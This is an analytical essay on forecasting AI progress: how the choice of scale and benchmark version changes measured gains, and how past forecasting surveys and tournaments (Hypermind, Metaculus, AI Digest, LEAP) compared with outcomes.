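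A gap can change direction in a predictable way. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models the most advanced systems and cheaper ones as following the same path at different speeds from the same starting point. On tasks of any fixed length, the advanced systems pull ahead at first, and the cheaper ones catch up later as both approach a 100 percent success rate. The gap in success rates widens and then narrows, even though the ratio between the two time horizons keeps growing. To predict the direction correctly, a forecaster has to know roughly when the gap in success rates will start to narrow, and the question has to specify whether the gap is in success rates or time horizons.

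## Why the size of AI progress depends on the scale

Scoring size separately runs into a different problem: AI progress has no agreed unit. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 50 percent one year, 75 percent the next and 92 percent the year after. In percentage points, progress slowed, because the first gain was 25 and the second was 17. In log-odds, it sped up. The log-odds of a score *p* are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

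log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The three scores become 0, 1.10 and 2.44, so the gains are 1.10 and 1.34.

| Scale | First gain | Second gain | Pace | Third-year score if the first gain had repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25 | 17 | slower | 100% |
| Log-odds | 1.10 | 1.34 | faster | 90% |
| Halvings of the error rate | 1.00 | 1.64 | faster | 87.5% |

All three scales are order-preserving, meaning that a better score always gets a higher number. A score that rises on one such scale rises on all of them, but the size of the rise can differ. For any three rising scores, progress speeds up on some order-preserving scales and slows down on others.

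Direction relative to a trend also depends on the scale. The actual score of 92 is below the trend in percentage points but above it on the other two scales, so a forecast of "above trend" could be right or wrong depending on the scale used for the trend.

The scale can also change which forecaster did better. Suppose one forecaster had predicted 84 percent for the third year and another had predicted 99 percent. The second was closer in percentage points, missing by 7 instead of 8. But the first was closer in log-odds, missing by 0.78 instead of 2.15.

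Progress in chess programs can be linear or exponential depending on the scale, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Researchers often describe it as linear because the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen by similar amounts each year. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of beating an opponent, and on that measure the same progress is exponential.

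METR's time horizons have caused a similar dispute. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which implies steady exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons themselves and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. Their curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's line, but they measured the error on the unlogged scale, where the longest time horizons dominate, rather than on the log scale METR used for its fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

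Later data counted against their curve. An S-curve of this kind can at most double after it starts to slow. GPT-5, released two months after the slowdown began on their curve, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve implied a plateau below about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. New data can therefore rule out a particular curve, even though they can't show which scale is right.

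### Percentage points and log-odds

Percentage points count every question equally, so the size of a gain depends on how many easy and hard questions the designers included. In FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, roughly a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. If AI systems solved them strictly in order of level, the first 25 points would represent undergraduate mathematics and the last 25 would represent research. But Epoch AI points out that the levels don't cleanly separate the problems AI can solve from those it can't, partly because a system can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument.

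Log-odds account for gains becoming harder near 0 and 100 percent, but they can make tiny changes look very large. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent counts as much as going from 50 to 91 percent. On SWE-Bench Verified, which has 500 problems, going from 499 solved problems to 500 would count as an infinite gain.

Benchmark data don't clearly favor either scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested two assumptions about how a system's underlying capability determines its score. The first was an S-shaped logistic curve, which makes log-odds the natural scale for a single benchmark. The second was a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, which makes percentage points the natural scale between those limits. The logistic curve explained 86.4 percent of the variation in scores, and the straight line 86.8 percent. These results don't show whether the move from 50 to 75 to 92 was a slowdown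 or an acceleration.

### Doublings of the time horizon

METR models the chance that an AI system with time horizon *h* completes a task of length *t*, in human working time, as

chance of success = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

where σ converts log-odds back into a probability and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Analysts usually measure growth in doublings of *h*.

This scale has no upper limit, but Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark. Time horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, a difference of five to seven doublings.

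The size of progress also depends on the required success rate. Under METR's formula, the 80 percent time horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>, where *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. If β is the same for every system, the two horizons grow by the same factor. Otherwise, one can grow faster than the other, and a forecaster could be right about how much one grows and wrong about the other.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that, for recent models, reasonable alternatives to the usual curve lowered the 50 percent time horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, a difference of about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress if time horizons double every 129 days. METR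 considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the modelling assumptions.

One result raises doubts even about the direction of progress. When METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was much steeper and crossed 50 percent success at a shorter task length. A system could therefore do better on the tasks and get a shorter time horizon.

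### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to solve the problem of units by estimating one capability number for each model from its scores on many benchmarks. The formula is

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Models that have taken several of the same tests make it possible to compare others that have taken different ones.

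Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows why percentage points on different benchmarks aren't interchangeable. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty but different slopes.

| Capability index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

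A ten-point gain in the index corresponds to a gain of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. If an analyst averaged forecast errors in percentage points across the two benchmarks, the same misjudgment of AI progress would count more than twice as much on ARC-AGI.

The index's zero and unit are also arbitrary, since Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that equality depends on the logistic formula. The spacing has some outside support, since capability estimates from the original version of the method correlated strongly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (*R*² = 0.85). When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

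The choice of benchmarks also affects the measured rate of progress. The Rosetta Stone paper repeatedly left out a random share of its benchmarks, and the estimated growth rate mostly ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 of its units a year. Capability rose at both ends of that range, but a forecaster who predicted 0.54 could have been about 25 percent too high or 16 percent too low.

Scoring ability with a single number also assumes that whoever is better at one kind of task is generally better at the others. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI but close to chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single index can't rank both groups correctly on both tests, so the paper's analysis uses four.

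### Ceilings and wrong answer keys

Many benchmarks contain mistakes, which can keep the highest achievable score well below 100 percent. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10 percent of SWE-Bench Verified's problems are faulty. A system that solved all the others might score only 90 to 95 percent.

This matters most on scales that stretch the top of the range. Suppose faulty questions give the benchmark in the first example a true ceiling of 95 percent. Replacing the share of wrong answers with the distance to that ceiling changes the gains from 1.10 and 1.34 to 1.22 and 2.10. Under this assumption, the second gain is 73 percent larger than the first, rather than 22 percent larger.

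FrontierMath had far more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If every flag was correct, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67 percent, plus any answers that happened to match a faulty key. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Anyone who had forecast a score on the old version needed to know which version would be used to score the forecast.

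Faulty tasks also limit how high a success rate researchers can study. METR warns that if such tasks kept every system below 98 percent success, its method would estimate every system's 99 percent time horizon as zero.

### When the test or the tester changes

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence behind AI forecasts up to August 2026. One question was whether gains on an old version of a test can be compared with gains on a new one. For systems that had taken both, Costa fitted the line

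new score = *a* + *b* × old score

with both scores on the same chosen scale. If *b* is 1, the new version shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the size of gains unchanged.

From METR's Time Horizon 1.0 to Time Horizon 1.1, the slope in doublings was 1.206 (95 percent confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 on the new one. A correct forecast of three doublings on the old version would get a gain ratio of only 0.83 if scored on the new version, which would show about 3.6 doublings. The slope estimate uses only seven systems, but leaving out any one of them still gave a slope between 1.126 and 1.275.

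Costa also compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Here the answer depended on the scale:

| Scale | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.976 |
| Probit (another S-shaped scale) | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

On the first two scales, gains on the two tests look about the same size. In percentage points, gains on the newer test look almost a third larger, and on the last scale they look twice as large. Only six systems were tested on both versions, too few to tell which description is right. The log-odds slope, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.793 to 1.159. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent change in slope would take 23 to 31 such systems.

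The evidence also comes from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results and estimates in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon program. Costa chose the systems and benchmarks, so this share doesn't describe all AI testing. But a single flaw in METR's tasks could affect most of those results and make a forecaster look too cautious or too bold on many questions.

A change of evaluator can distort a forecast's apparent error even when the questions stay the same. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath, while the highest score in Epoch AI's own tests was about 18.7 percent. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* includes a comment suggesting that OpenAI's higher scores could reflect more computing power, tools, or a majority vote over several attempts. The AI Digest survey took its starting value after o3 from OpenAI but its final score, 40.7 percent, from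 Epoch AI. By Epoch AI's measurements, the gain was 22 points. A forecaster who expected a 22-point gain and added it to OpenAI's 25 percent would have predicted 47 percent and appeared to overshoot by about six points.

OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, changed while the survey's forecasts were open. A July 2025 update altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Epoch AI later revised the year's final score from 66.3 to 72.6 percent. The revision doubled the error of the survey's median forecast of 60 percent, from 6.3 points to 12.6.

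### What to fix before anyone forecasts

To make a size score fair, whoever writes the question should specify:

- the version of the benchmark, with a saved copy of the tasks and answer key
- who will run the test, and with what tools, computing budget and number of attempts
- a starting value that the same evaluator measured in the same way
- the scale for measuring size and extending the trend, including any ceiling below 100 percent
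- what happens if someone corrects or replaces the test.

Forecasting questions can easily be vague about what happens if the scale changes. The Manifold question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores if Epoch AI changes its method. But if the meaning of the scores changes, whoever settles the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. Forecasters then have to predict that person's judgment as well as AI progress.

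For this index, the question would be more robust if forecasters gave the gain as a multiple of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That gap is now 20 points, so the 15-point gain in Cotra's forecast would be 0.75. Epoch AI could then change the index's zero or unit without affecting the answer. Re-estimating the models' capabilities from new data could still affect it, so the starting and ending scores should come from the same release of the index.

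### What can still be compared

Several comparisons are valid on every order-preserving scale, even if nobody fixed the scale in advance. An outcome above a stated threshold stays above it, so the Brier score at that threshold doesn't change. An 80 percent credible interval that contains the outcome on one scale contains it on all of them. When two forecasters both guessed too low, the one with the higher forecast was closer on any scale. The ranking of two forecasters can change only if the outcome lies between their forecasts, as it did with 84 and 99.

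The log score for full distributions also gives the same ranking on any smooth order-preserving scale. Changing the scale multiplies every forecaster's probability density at the outcome by the same factor. This shifts all the log scores by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. Rankings by the CRPS or the gain ratio can change with the scale.

A change of scale doesn't affect these comparisons, but a new version of the test can rank systems differently. The simplest remedy is to run the old version again when the question closes. If that is impossible, the organizer needs enough systems tested on both versions to work out where the old threshold lies on the new one.

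## What forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue show

Since 2019, several contests and surveys have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress, and the target dates of enough forecasts have passed to compare predicted changes with actual ones. Wherever the starting value is known, the typical forecast got the direction of change right. Errors in the size of the change ranged from very small to very large, with some forecasts too high and others too low.

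### The first surprises

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, organized a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH, tested language models. The other two tested how well computer vision systems recognize actions in videos and how well they recognize images altered to fool them (adversarial CIFAR-10).

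The forecasters expected the MATH score to rise from 6.9 percent to 12.7 percent by June 2022, but it reached 50.3 percent. The gain ratio, which is the predicted gain divided by the actual gain, was 0.13 (5.8 points against 43.4). The MMLU score was 44 percent in 2021, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*. The forecast was 57.1 percent and the outcome was about 67.5 percent, a gain ratio of 0.56. Both outcomes were outside the forecasters' 90 percent credible intervals. The forecasters did better on vision, where the video score ended 2.3 points above the forecast and the adversarial CIFAR-10 score ended 3.8 points below it.

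Weak incentives might explain some of this, since the prizes averaged only about $80 per participant for each benchmark, spread over four years. Hypermind's limit on how wide a distribution forecasters could enter might also have contributed. But Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and the group used software without that limit. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

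The gain ratio of 0.13 also depends on the date of a single paper. As Planned Obsolescence notes, the paper with the 50 percent result came out one day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was about 7 percent, although the paper mentioned an unpublished result of about 20 percent. If the paper had come out two days later, the 12.7 percent forecast would have been too high instead of far too low, and the gain ratio would have been undefined because the best published score would not have changed. The forecasters would still have been too cautious about the following years, since they didn't expect MATH to pass 50 percent until 2025.

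In the summer of 2022, forecasters again predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores, this time for June 30, 2023. The actual scores were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts this time. He gave a 41 percent chance that the MATH score would be lower than it turned out to be and a 66 percent chance that the MMLU score would be, so he was slightly too high on MATH and somewhat too low on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had the MATH result within their range but badly underestimated MMLU again, with a July 2022 median of 72.5 percent and a gain ratio of 0.26.

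### Benchmarks too low, other measures too high

A larger tournament on Metaculus, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, shows a more complicated pattern than forecasters simply underestimating AI. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, he found the outcome's percentile in the crowd's forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased and have the right spread, these percentiles should be scattered evenly between 0 and 100.

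Prieto found no evidence of bias over all 69 questions together, because errors on different subjects canceled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that could have been chance.

The overestimates were often large. When the crowd was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecast distributions had been accurate, four times as many outcomes would have fallen in the second range as in the first.

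Prieto doubts that all the measures were relevant to AI. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the economic results may not apply to later years.

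The same mix of errors appeared in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various dangers answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 questions with known answers, including four on AI. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

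| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress was faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. But the four outcomes all reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent outcomes would be. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

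### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey is the most useful record for comparing direction and size, because it has a starting value, a median forecast and an outcome for seven quantities. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had 421 participants. Each question came with background information, usually including the latest value, and asked for the value at the end of 2025. All the questions were optional, and between 317 and 380 people answered each of these seven.

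The respondents weren't typical of AI researchers or of the public. The organizers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73 percent had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

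Five of the seven quantities were scores on the benchmarks RE-Bench, Cybench, SWE-Bench Verified, OSWorld and FrontierMath. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 matches the performance of the code provided and 1 matches that of an expert's solution. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The sixth quantity was the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning a month's revenue multiplied by 12. The seventh was the share of Americans who tell the polling company Gallup that computers or advancing technology are the country's most important problem.

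The last column gives the share of respondents' 80 percent credible intervals that contained the outcome. Entering an interval was optional, and between 111 and 149 people gave a valid one for each quantity.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Gain ratio | Intervals containing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 | 87% |
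| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 77% |
| Annualized revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 | 58% |
| Public concern | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 6.6 | 73% |

All seven median forecasts got the direction right, but all seven quantities rose, so always predicting a rise would have done equally well. Public concern is the only one that could easily have fallen, and one correct forecast of it is no evidence of skill.

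Accuracy on size varied much more. The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but respondents predicted less than half of the increase in revenue. They expected public concern to rise more than six times as much as it did. A gain ratio above 2 means that a forecast of no change would have been closer to the outcome, as it would have been for public concern. Respondents easily beat that baseline on the other six quantities.

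Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote for their Cybench forecasts and found two likely causes of the underestimate. Some respondents judged the tasks to be hard without extending the trend in scores. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were working hard to raise their scores and that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is unsure why the score stopped at 81 percent.

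Some respondents did not consider what was possible on RE-Bench and forecast scores above about 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest achievable average. The close match between the forecast and the outcome on RE-Bench is less certain than it looks, because the outcome comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Nobody tested two other leading models, which might have scored higher and made the forecast too low.

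### How much the starting value matters

Several starting values in the table can be disputed. Binksmith and colleagues didn't count the 71.7 percent that OpenAI reported for o3 on SWE-Bench Verified, because o3 had five attempts at each problem and kept the best. By their account, the best score from single attempts rose from 55 to 62 percent that December. The survey told respondents that the Cybench record was 35 percent, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had measured a score of 45 percent.

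| Quantity | Other starting value | Gain ratio in the first table | New gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 (after o3) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 62% (single attempts) | 1.27 | 1.38 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% (o3, best of five) | 1.27 | 1.77 |
| Cybench | 45% (government test) | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| FrontierMath | 24% (o3) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Annualized revenue | $6.4 billion (later estimate) | 0.44 | 0.40 |
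| Public concern | 0.45% (average over a longer period) | 6.6 | 8.9 |

The new ratios are all at least as far from 1 as the old ones. That follows from the formula, which can also be written as

gain ratio = 1 + (*f* − *y*) / (*y* − *x*)

The error, *f* − *y*, doesn't depend on the starting value *x*. But if an analyst finds a more recent starting value that makes the actual change, *y* − *x*, smaller, the same error is a larger fraction of that change, and the forecaster's gain ratio can look worse.

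FrontierMath is the exception. Its ratio hardly changes because the median forecast was only 0.7 points from the outcome. But that median, and so the ratio of 0.98, comes from combining forecasts made before the o3 announcement with forecasts made after it, and the two groups erred in opposite directions. Binksmith and colleagues report that the median before the announcement was below the 24 percent that o3 then scored, so those forecasters predicted less than 57 percent of the gain. According to Epoch AI, the median of the later forecasts was somewhat too high.

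A better starting value would probably have changed the revenue forecasts too. The $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI later estimated the companies' total at the end of that year as $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. If they had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, they would have predicted about $21.8 billion, for a gain ratio of 0.64. The outdated figure explains part of the miss, but the companies' revenue also grew to 4.75 times its starting level in a year, faster than most respondents expected.

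Confusion about the question may have contributed. Respondents who overlooked the word "annualized" might have predicted the companies' total revenue for the year, which is lower for a growing company. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two to the full year, and the rest were vague. Cotra, who came third in the survey, did misread the question, but concluded that this didn't explain her $17 billion forecast, because she had multiplied the annualized figure given in the survey to get it.

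The gain ratios also depend on the choice of scale. Revenue has the lowest ratio in the first table, but dollars may be the wrong unit for something that grows by multiples. If revenue is measured in doublings, its ratio rises from 0.44 to 0.66. If benchmark scores are measured in log-odds, the Cybench ratio falls from 0.57 to 0.52, which would make Cybench the quantity on which respondents were most cautious. The other percentage benchmarks keep their order, with ratios of 0.73 for OSWorld, 0.99 for FrontierMath and 1.44 for SWE-Bench Verified.

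### Intervals and individual records

Across the seven quantities, about 77 percent of the forecasters' 80 percent intervals contained the outcome. That is close to the 80 percent expected, but it is based on only seven outcomes. Coverage on a single question shows what share of forecasters were surprised. That share was highest for revenue, where 42 percent of the intervals missed the outcome.

The forecasts of public concern also look less bad when judged by their intervals than by their gain ratio of 6.6. Nearly three-quarters of the intervals included the actual figure. Most respondents who gave an interval thought that public concern might barely change, even though the median forecast was a rise to 2 percent. The actual rise was about a quarter of a percentage point, which is so small that a modest error produces an extreme ratio. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round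 number such as 1 or 2 percent.

Individual forecasters could do well overall and still make large errors in both directions. Cotra overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, but greatly underestimated revenue. Three AI Futures Project staff members finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the project. They did better than most respondents on Cybench, which rose faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly, so expecting more change in everything doesn't explain both results. Their worst results relative to other respondents were on SWE-Bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress.

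Expecting human-level AI soon made little difference to accuracy. Respondents who expected it by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. Their average score on the benchmark questions was slightly worse (−0.014 against +0.059, on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Expert forecasts for 2026

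The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every month. Its results suggest that forecasts of benchmark scores are still too cautious. The median expert expected a score of 14 percent in 2026 on hard programming problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, GPT-5.2 has already scored 33 percent, so the question can't resolve below that.

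The starting value comes from a reader's comment on the institute's post. When the institute asked the question, the best models had each solved one of 15 problems, or 6.7 percent. That gives a gain ratio of about 0.28 so far, and any higher score before the end of 2026 will reduce it. But the gain is four problems, from one to five, and the median expert expected the best model to solve about two. The commenter also notes that the four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so the number of problems that at least one AI system could solve had grown less than the record score suggests.

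The panel's survey on the 80 percent time horizon opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert expected the horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 3.5 hours, and the public's was 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. The new record exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and covered 84 percent of the rise that the median expert expected.

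Projecting the trend would have given higher figures than all three groups' median forecasts. If the 80 percent horizon grows at the same rate as the 50 percent one, the doubling times discussed earlier, 188 and 129 days, imply horizons of about 3.8 and 5.9 hours by December 31. The May result doesn't yet show whether these projections are more accurate, but if the record is above 3.8 hours at the end of the year, the lower projection will have been closer than all three medians.

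AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey, which closed in January and asked for forecasts of values at the end of 2026. Cotra checked her own forecasts early and judged in August that AI was reaching her task milestones roughly 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted (Planned Obsolescence, *hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Most of those milestones are qualitative, such as organizing a children's party, so they can't be used to calculate gain ratios.

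### Did forecasters know which benchmarks would rise most?

A forecaster can get several sizes roughly right by knowing how much benchmarks usually rise in a year, so a median forecast close to the outcome doesn't prove skill at predicting size. The AI Digest survey allows a rough check of this on the four benchmarks scored in percent.

| Benchmark | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 33.0 points | 25.9 points |
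| Cybench | 27.0 points | 47.0 points |
| OSWorld | 35.5 points | 48.1 points |
| FrontierMath | 38.0 points | 38.7 points |
| Average | 33.4 points | 39.9 points |

The median forecasts missed by an average of 10.1 points. Adding the average forecast gain, 33.4 points, to every starting value would have given an average miss of 10.3. The respondents expected the smallest gain on Cybench, which had the second-largest, and the correlation between forecast and actual gains was slightly negative, at −0.19. So the respondents had a good idea of how much benchmarks would rise in general, but there is no sign here that they knew which ones would rise most.

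Four benchmarks are far too few to rule out that knowledge. Knowing the general size of the gains was itself an achievement, since the Hypermind forecasters of 2021 had expected gains of only 6 points on MATH and 13 on MMLU. A forecast of no change would have missed by 39.9 points on average, four times as much as the crowd did.

### Did anyone beat the trend?

Metaculus analyzed all its resolved AI questions in 2023, including 88 whose answer was a number or a date. With each question's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the crowd's average CRPS was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a baseline that treated every value in the range as equally likely. The crowd's skill against that baseline was 0.44, and Metaculus calculates that luck would almost never produce so large an advantage. But this baseline doesn't use even the current value, so it is much easier to beat than the trend baseline. Prieto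 used a similar baseline for the tournament and found that about 70 percent of the crowd's forecasts beat it.

The persuasion tournament provides a proper comparison of forecasts with baselines. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual participants beat neither the no-change baseline nor the trend baseline across the 38 questions. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change baseline, but none that it beat the trend baseline.

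That result covers bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI. The simple baselines did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast for MATH or MMLU would have done badly, so the overall result doesn't show that assuming no change is a good way to forecast AI. The tournament also isn't evidence that forecasters beat trends.

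The background information given to respondents in the AI Digest survey is enough to build trend baselines for two of the quantities. It showed that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, and that Anthropic's had grown from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024. Extending both growth rates to December 2025 and leaving xAI at $0.1 billion gives a total of about $24.6 billion. This total was $5.8 billion below the outcome, while the median forecast was $14.4 billion below it. The median forecast also had the direction wrong relative to the trend, since it was below $24.6 billion and the outcome was above.

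Using a shorter window to set the baseline reverses the result. OpenAI's revenue grew only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024, and extending that rate lowers the baseline to about $12 billion. Compared with this baseline, the crowd was closer to the outcome and right about the direction.

On OSWorld, the result depends on the scale used. The best score was 12.24 percent in April 2024 and 24.5 percent at the end of 2024. The crowd predicted 60 percent for the end of 2025, and the outcome was 72.6 percent.

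| How the trend continues | Projected score | Closer to the outcome | Crowd's direction against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of points per month | 43% | crowd | right |
| Same rise in log-odds per month | 54% | crowd | right |
| Same percentage growth per month | 69% | trend | wrong |

Each of these trends is based on only two scores, and nobody chose a projection method before the outcome was known. The survey therefore doesn't show whether the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than extrapolating the trend, even for the quantities where a trend can be calculated.

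The same shortage of evidence makes it hard to tell from these records whether predicting direction and predicting size are separate skills. The AI Digest crowd was right about direction all seven times but inaccurate about size, with gain ratios from 0.44 to 6.6. But every quantity rose, so this record doesn't show that the crowd was more skilled at predicting direction than size. A better test would compare forecasters on a direction that is hard to predict, such as whether progress will be faster or slower than a trend fixed in advance.

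## What forecasts of faster or slower progress show

Predicting whether AI progress will speed up or slow down is much harder than predicting that a record will rise. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought the time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the year's doubling time at about 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically, so progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than before. Anyone who had forecast eight hours would have been right that progress would beat its trend, but would have overestimated the time horizon by 1.8 doublings.

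### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra's time-horizon forecast seems to have the opposite fault. Her January median of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was only slightly above the long-run trend of just under 20. Her 60 percent interval ran from 15 hours to about 40. She expected METR to be unable to measure a horizon as long as the upper figure precisely, and 40 hours was her guess at its true length.

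In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had reached about five. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is close to Opus 4.5's estimate, and the top is almost three times Cotra's median for December, so the estimate alone couldn't show that her forecast was too low.

Cotra put more weight on the individual tasks. METR estimated that 19 of the software tasks in its test would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on March 5, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

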